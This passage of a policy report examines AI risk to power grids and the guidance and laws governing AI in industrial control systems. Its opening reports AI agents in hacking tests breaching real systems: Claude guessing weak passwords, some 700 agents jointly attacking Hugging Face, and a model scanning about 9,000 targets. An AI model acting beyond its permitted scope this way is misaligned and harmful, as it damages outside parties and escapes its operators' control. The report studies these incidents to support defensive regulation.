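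Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training, which Anthropic's August update says covered higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks. The company promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside evaluators, and began discussing an independent review with METR.

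### Could an agent reach the grid by accident?

None of these incidents is known to have disrupted a power grid. Hugging Face distributes software and data, and the Australian portal held statistics. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless addressed its notice about the Hugging Face attack partly to infrastructure operators.

The attack weakens GovAI's argument that coordination is the main obstacle to a huge blackout, because about 700 agents divided up their work without human direction. But they attacked only one company, often interfered with each other and lost their access within about two days. They also didn't need to understand physical equipment, whereas someone attacking the grid would.

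Damage could also have spread through Hugging Face's customers, as it did with LiteLLM. The agents proposed a change to one of the company's private code repositories, but the change was never released. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its published software was clean.

An accident at a small utility is easier to imagine than a blackout. Claude mostly got into real systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. The research model that eventually stopped had already scanned about 9,000 targets. If a test on a simulated industrial control system, such as AISI's Cooling Tower, were accidentally connected to the internet, an agent could find a real water pump with a default password and treat it as part of the exercise.

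## Rules for adding AI to industrial control systems

An AI agent that mistakes a real pump for part of a test can do harm only if the pump accepts its commands, so the risk depends heavily on what utilities connect and how. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adding AI to operational technology (OT). CISA and ASD's ACSC, which led the work, state that following the guidance is voluntary. Binding rules in Europe and North America do not cover many of the AI tools that grid operators are trying.

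### The four principles

The agencies first want operators to understand how AI fails, including through drift, false alarms and the gradual loss of manual skills among staff who rely on it. They also want operators to ask whether they need AI, since an established method might work with less risk. An operator that goes ahead should decide who is responsible for the system and test it thoroughly. The last principle is to keep people in charge of physical safety and ensure the plant can keep running if the AI fails.

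In their firmest advice, CISA and ASD's ACSC say that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". By safety they mean protecting people and property from physical harm. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, partly because LLMs hallucinate. An LLM could still summarise maintenance records, but it would come close to making a safety decision if an operator relied on its summary when deciding to keep a damaged transformer running.

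The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change how equipment behaves, which the agencies don't forbid, they recommend fixed safety limits and points at which a person has to step in.

### A cloud assistant for substation data

If the utility with the overheating transformer wants a cloud-hosted assistant to read its substation data and recommend when to take equipment out of service, it should start with the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask where the model runs, what software the product contains and whether the vendor will train on their data. The contract should also let the utility turn AI features off and require the vendor to report any sign that the AI gives bad advice. These terms prevent some surprises, but a vendor can't disclose a fault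 it hasn't found, and a small utility may struggle to get them.

The utility then sends its readings out through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The readings go to a staging server outside the control network and from there to the cloud. An intruder at the vendor can't use this link to send a command to a breaker, but could still steal the data. The utility should therefore send temperatures and loads but keep back its network diagrams, which stay useful to an attacker for years. The diode doesn't secure other connections, such as a forgotten maintenance modem in the same substation.

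Suppose an AI assistant reports that a transformer is overheating and recommends disconnecting it. The recommendation appears on a screen that isn't connected to the breaker. An engineer checks a second sensor or sends someone to look at the transformer, and if she agrees, she gives the command through the ordinary control system. The assistant therefore can't cause an outage alone. But after a hundred good recommendations the engineer may stop checking, a danger that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls rubber-stamping.

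The utility should first test how the assistant fails. On separate equipment, engineers could feed it a temperature reading that never changes, conflicting readings from two sensors and a manual with the wrong limit, then check whether it detects the errors. The agencies recommend moving from simple tests to realistic ones with real hardware, and only then to the working grid.

They also advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the assistant checks 500 transformers a day and a dangerous fault develops once every 100 days, or once every 50,000 checks. If the assistant is "99% accurate" and wrongly flags 1% of healthy transformers, engineers will get about 500 false alarms for each real fault, which could make it useless. To keep false alarms to ten per fault, it could wrongly flag a healthy transformer only once in 5,000 checks.

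Testing catches only the failures that engineers think to test for. The vendor might also replace the model a month after testing, so the utility needs advance notice of updates and time to repeat its tests.

Finally, the utility must be able to work without the assistant. It might stop using the assistant whenever fresh data hasn't arrived for ten minutes, or after two bad recommendations in a week. Operators would then rely on their ordinary alarms, which should have been running all along. A cloud outage would no longer threaten control of the substation, but the utility would still need enough trained people to do the work by hand. It might not have them if it cut control-room staff because the assistant saved them time. Regular shifts without the assistant would show whether the staff can manage.

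### Planning for an intruder who is already inside

The safeguards around the assistant don't help much if an attacker gets into the control network some other way. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, addresses this problem. Under "zero trust", a user or device doesn't get access just because it is inside the network. Designers assume an intruder has broken in and try to limit where the intruder can go next.

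In the substation example, all remote users would have to connect through a jump host, a closely monitored computer that requires more than a password to log in. The utility would also keep its office and control-room login systems separate, so that an attacker couldn't use a stolen office account to open a breaker.

CISA and its partners consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to copy the office version of zero trust directly into industrial plants. A routine security scan can knock an old controller offline. Encryption can delay an urgent command, and the digital certificates it relies on can expire. The agencies therefore generally prefer digital signatures, which show that a command is genuine without hiding its contents. If a certificate expires, the equipment can still read the command and keep working. Operators also need emergency accounts that bypass normal restrictions, because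 measures meant to keep intruders out could also block operators.

The advice most relevant to cloud AI is to design each part of the control network to run without outside connections. If a substation's relays and local controls keep working when the cloud service fails, customers still have electricity even though the utility loses the AI assistant's advice.

### What European law will require

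The European Union's AI Act will require some of these precautions for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. Developers will have to show that a system meets safety requirements before anyone uses it. Reed and colleagues explain that organisations using one will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, check the quality of its input data, keep logs and suspend it if risks emerge.

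These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and testing bodies that companies need weren't ready.

Even then, much of the AI in control rooms may fall outside the rules. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the rules cover a system only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an organisation the government has designated as a "critical entity". The same product could therefore be high-risk at a large utility and unregulated at a small one.

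In its published draft examples, the European Commission classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as a safety component, but not a demand forecast or a tool that warns a control room of a coming outage. The Commission reasons that the warning tool is only one precaution among several, and that a false warning doesn't create an outage. This is reasonable as long as operators keep using the other precautions. If they come to rely on the tool, they could assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning.

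The substation assistant is harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk tools includes one that detects unusual data to monitor critical grid functions. But the European Commission also describes a tool that finds unusual grid data for a human operator to check, and says it lacks a direct safety function. The assistant fits both descriptions, so its status might depend on how the vendor words the product manual. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

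A utility could also avoid the duties by installing the assistant before 2 December 2027. Systems in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Customers might lose the exemption if their vendor keeps replacing the model, but it is unclear how big a change would end it.

### Grid standards written for the utility's own computers

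In North America, NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards already bind companies that run the high-voltage grid, covering matters such as who may use its control computers. The standards aren't specific to AI, but they could block the assistant because it runs in the cloud. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a vendor's paper, explains that the standards assume a utility owns and directly controls its computers.

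Industry commentator Tom Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities risk breaching many CIP requirements if they move systems that monitor or operate the grid to the cloud. How the rules treat an AI assistant that only reads data and gives advice would depend on whether it counts as monitoring the grid. Smaller utilities under lighter rules may be freer to buy one.

Since 1 April 2026, a tightened NERC rule has required companies to document and control vendors' remote access to less critical sites, according to ABS Group's *NERC CIP-003-9 What Now*. The rule would cover a vendor logging in to the substation, but a one-way data flow avoids the need for such access.

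NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024) records that ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, and other companies asked for new cloud standards in July 2023. Three years later the standards were still drafts and placed no duties on utilities, according to HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026). Under the drafts, each utility would write a security plan that divides responsibilities between itself and its cloud provider. The drafting team also had to work out what evidence a provider could give a utility to prove compliance, which Energy Central's *NERC CIP* describes as one of the most important problems. A cloud company with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each one inspect its buildings.

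### What the precautions cost

Cost gives operators good reason to resist some of this advice. Even an inventory of equipment can be expensive. CISA and its partners acknowledge that a separate test system, or a monitoring tool on every part of an industrial network, might cost too much. They suggest monitoring the most important parts first. If a utility can't afford to do its own testing, they suggest asking vendors how they test. Asking is cheap, but it makes the utility depend on the vendor's honesty and skill.

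Old equipment is another obstacle, because many controllers can't check who is sending them a command and replacing them is slow. Utilities can instead put a firewall or jump host in front of an old controller. This is often the sensible choice, but they must then maintain and secure that device too, as the Polish attacks showed.

The strongest objection is that avoiding the cloud can make a utility less secure. NERC (2024) notes that cloud security tools offer better detection and analysis, which can limit the effects of an attack and speed up recovery. Makers of security software also increasingly expect their products to stay connected to the vendor's servers. A utility with one IT worker might be safer having a cloud company monitor its network at night than running a fully isolated system without monitoring.

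Some precautions also limit what AI can do. A one-way data link prevents an AI assistant from requesting another measurement, although an engineer can fetch it. Human approval is too slow for fast-acting batteries, so it makes more sense to have simple software reject any command outside fixed limits. This contains a single bad decision, but not a mistake that stays within the limits and is repeated across many batteries.

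### When many operators share a supplier

A demand forecast shows why checking each operator separately isn't enough. Suppose 20 utilities forecast their own demand, each with a typical error of 150 megawatts. Let σ be that error, n the number of utilities and ρ the correlation between any two utilities' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Then

typical total error = σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

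If the utilities' errors are unrelated, the total error is about 670 megawatts, because some forecasts are too high and others too low. It rises to about 1,740 megawatts if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 3,000 if every forecast is wrong in the same way. Each utility's own error is 150 megawatts in all three cases, so a regulator that tested them one at a time would see no difference.

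Utilities' errors in forecasting demand are already correlated because neighbouring utilities share weather. Using the same model could make those errors more correlated. Regional grid operators also make their own forecasts, which would help to catch a shared mistake unless they used that model too. The Commission's draft examples put demand forecasts outside the high-risk rules.

Reed and colleagues describe the same problem in finance, where AI agents trained on similar data could make the same trades without their owners agreeing to it. They also argue that a company using AI can't manage risks that only its suppliers know about, so regulation has to cover the suppliers too. Microsoft funds their research, although acting on this conclusion would probably mean more regulation for Microsoft.

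Financial regulators have begun to do this for cloud services. In November 2025 the EU designated 19 technology companies as critical to its financial sector, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). British regulators began overseeing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that they did so because one provider's failure could disrupt many firms at once. A cloud outage in October 2025 caused this kind of disruption, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

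The British rules require these companies to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. Thomas (2026) stresses in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that banks keep all their existing duties. The rules should make a failure less likely, but they don't reduce the number of banks that depend on each provider.

| Rules | Binding? | Protect one operator? | Address a supplier shared by many? |
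|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | No | Yes | Only through the questions each buyer asks |
| Zero-trust guide | No | Yes | Indirectly, by helping each site run alone |
| EU duties for safety components | From December 2027 | Yes, if the operator and product qualify | Partly, by requiring checks on the product |
| NERC's CIP standards | Yes | Yes | Very little, with cloud standards still in draft |
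| EU and UK financial rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, for designated suppliers |

The AI Act covers some shared models directly, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. But Reed and colleagues point out that the developer's documentation will be generic, because the developer can't predict how each customer will use the model. A developer may not know that its model helps to forecast demand for half a region's utilities. On the grid, the ride-through requirements planned for data centres are a rare example of rules that address many sites reacting in the same way.

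An energy regulator could adapt the financial approach. It would ask utilities which clouds and models they rely on, then work out how many megawatts would be at risk if each one failed or produced bad recommendations. Suppliers above a certain megawatt threshold would have to report incidents and release updates in stages. The regulator could also run a joint exercise in which every customer of one supplier switched to its manual fallback at once. The exercise would show whether they all relied on the same few contractors for help.

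Gathering the information shouldn't be very hard, since NERC already wants grid companies to collect data centres' backup-power settings. But an attacker who obtained the list would know which supplier to target, so the regulator would have to protect it at least as carefully as utilities protect their network diagrams.
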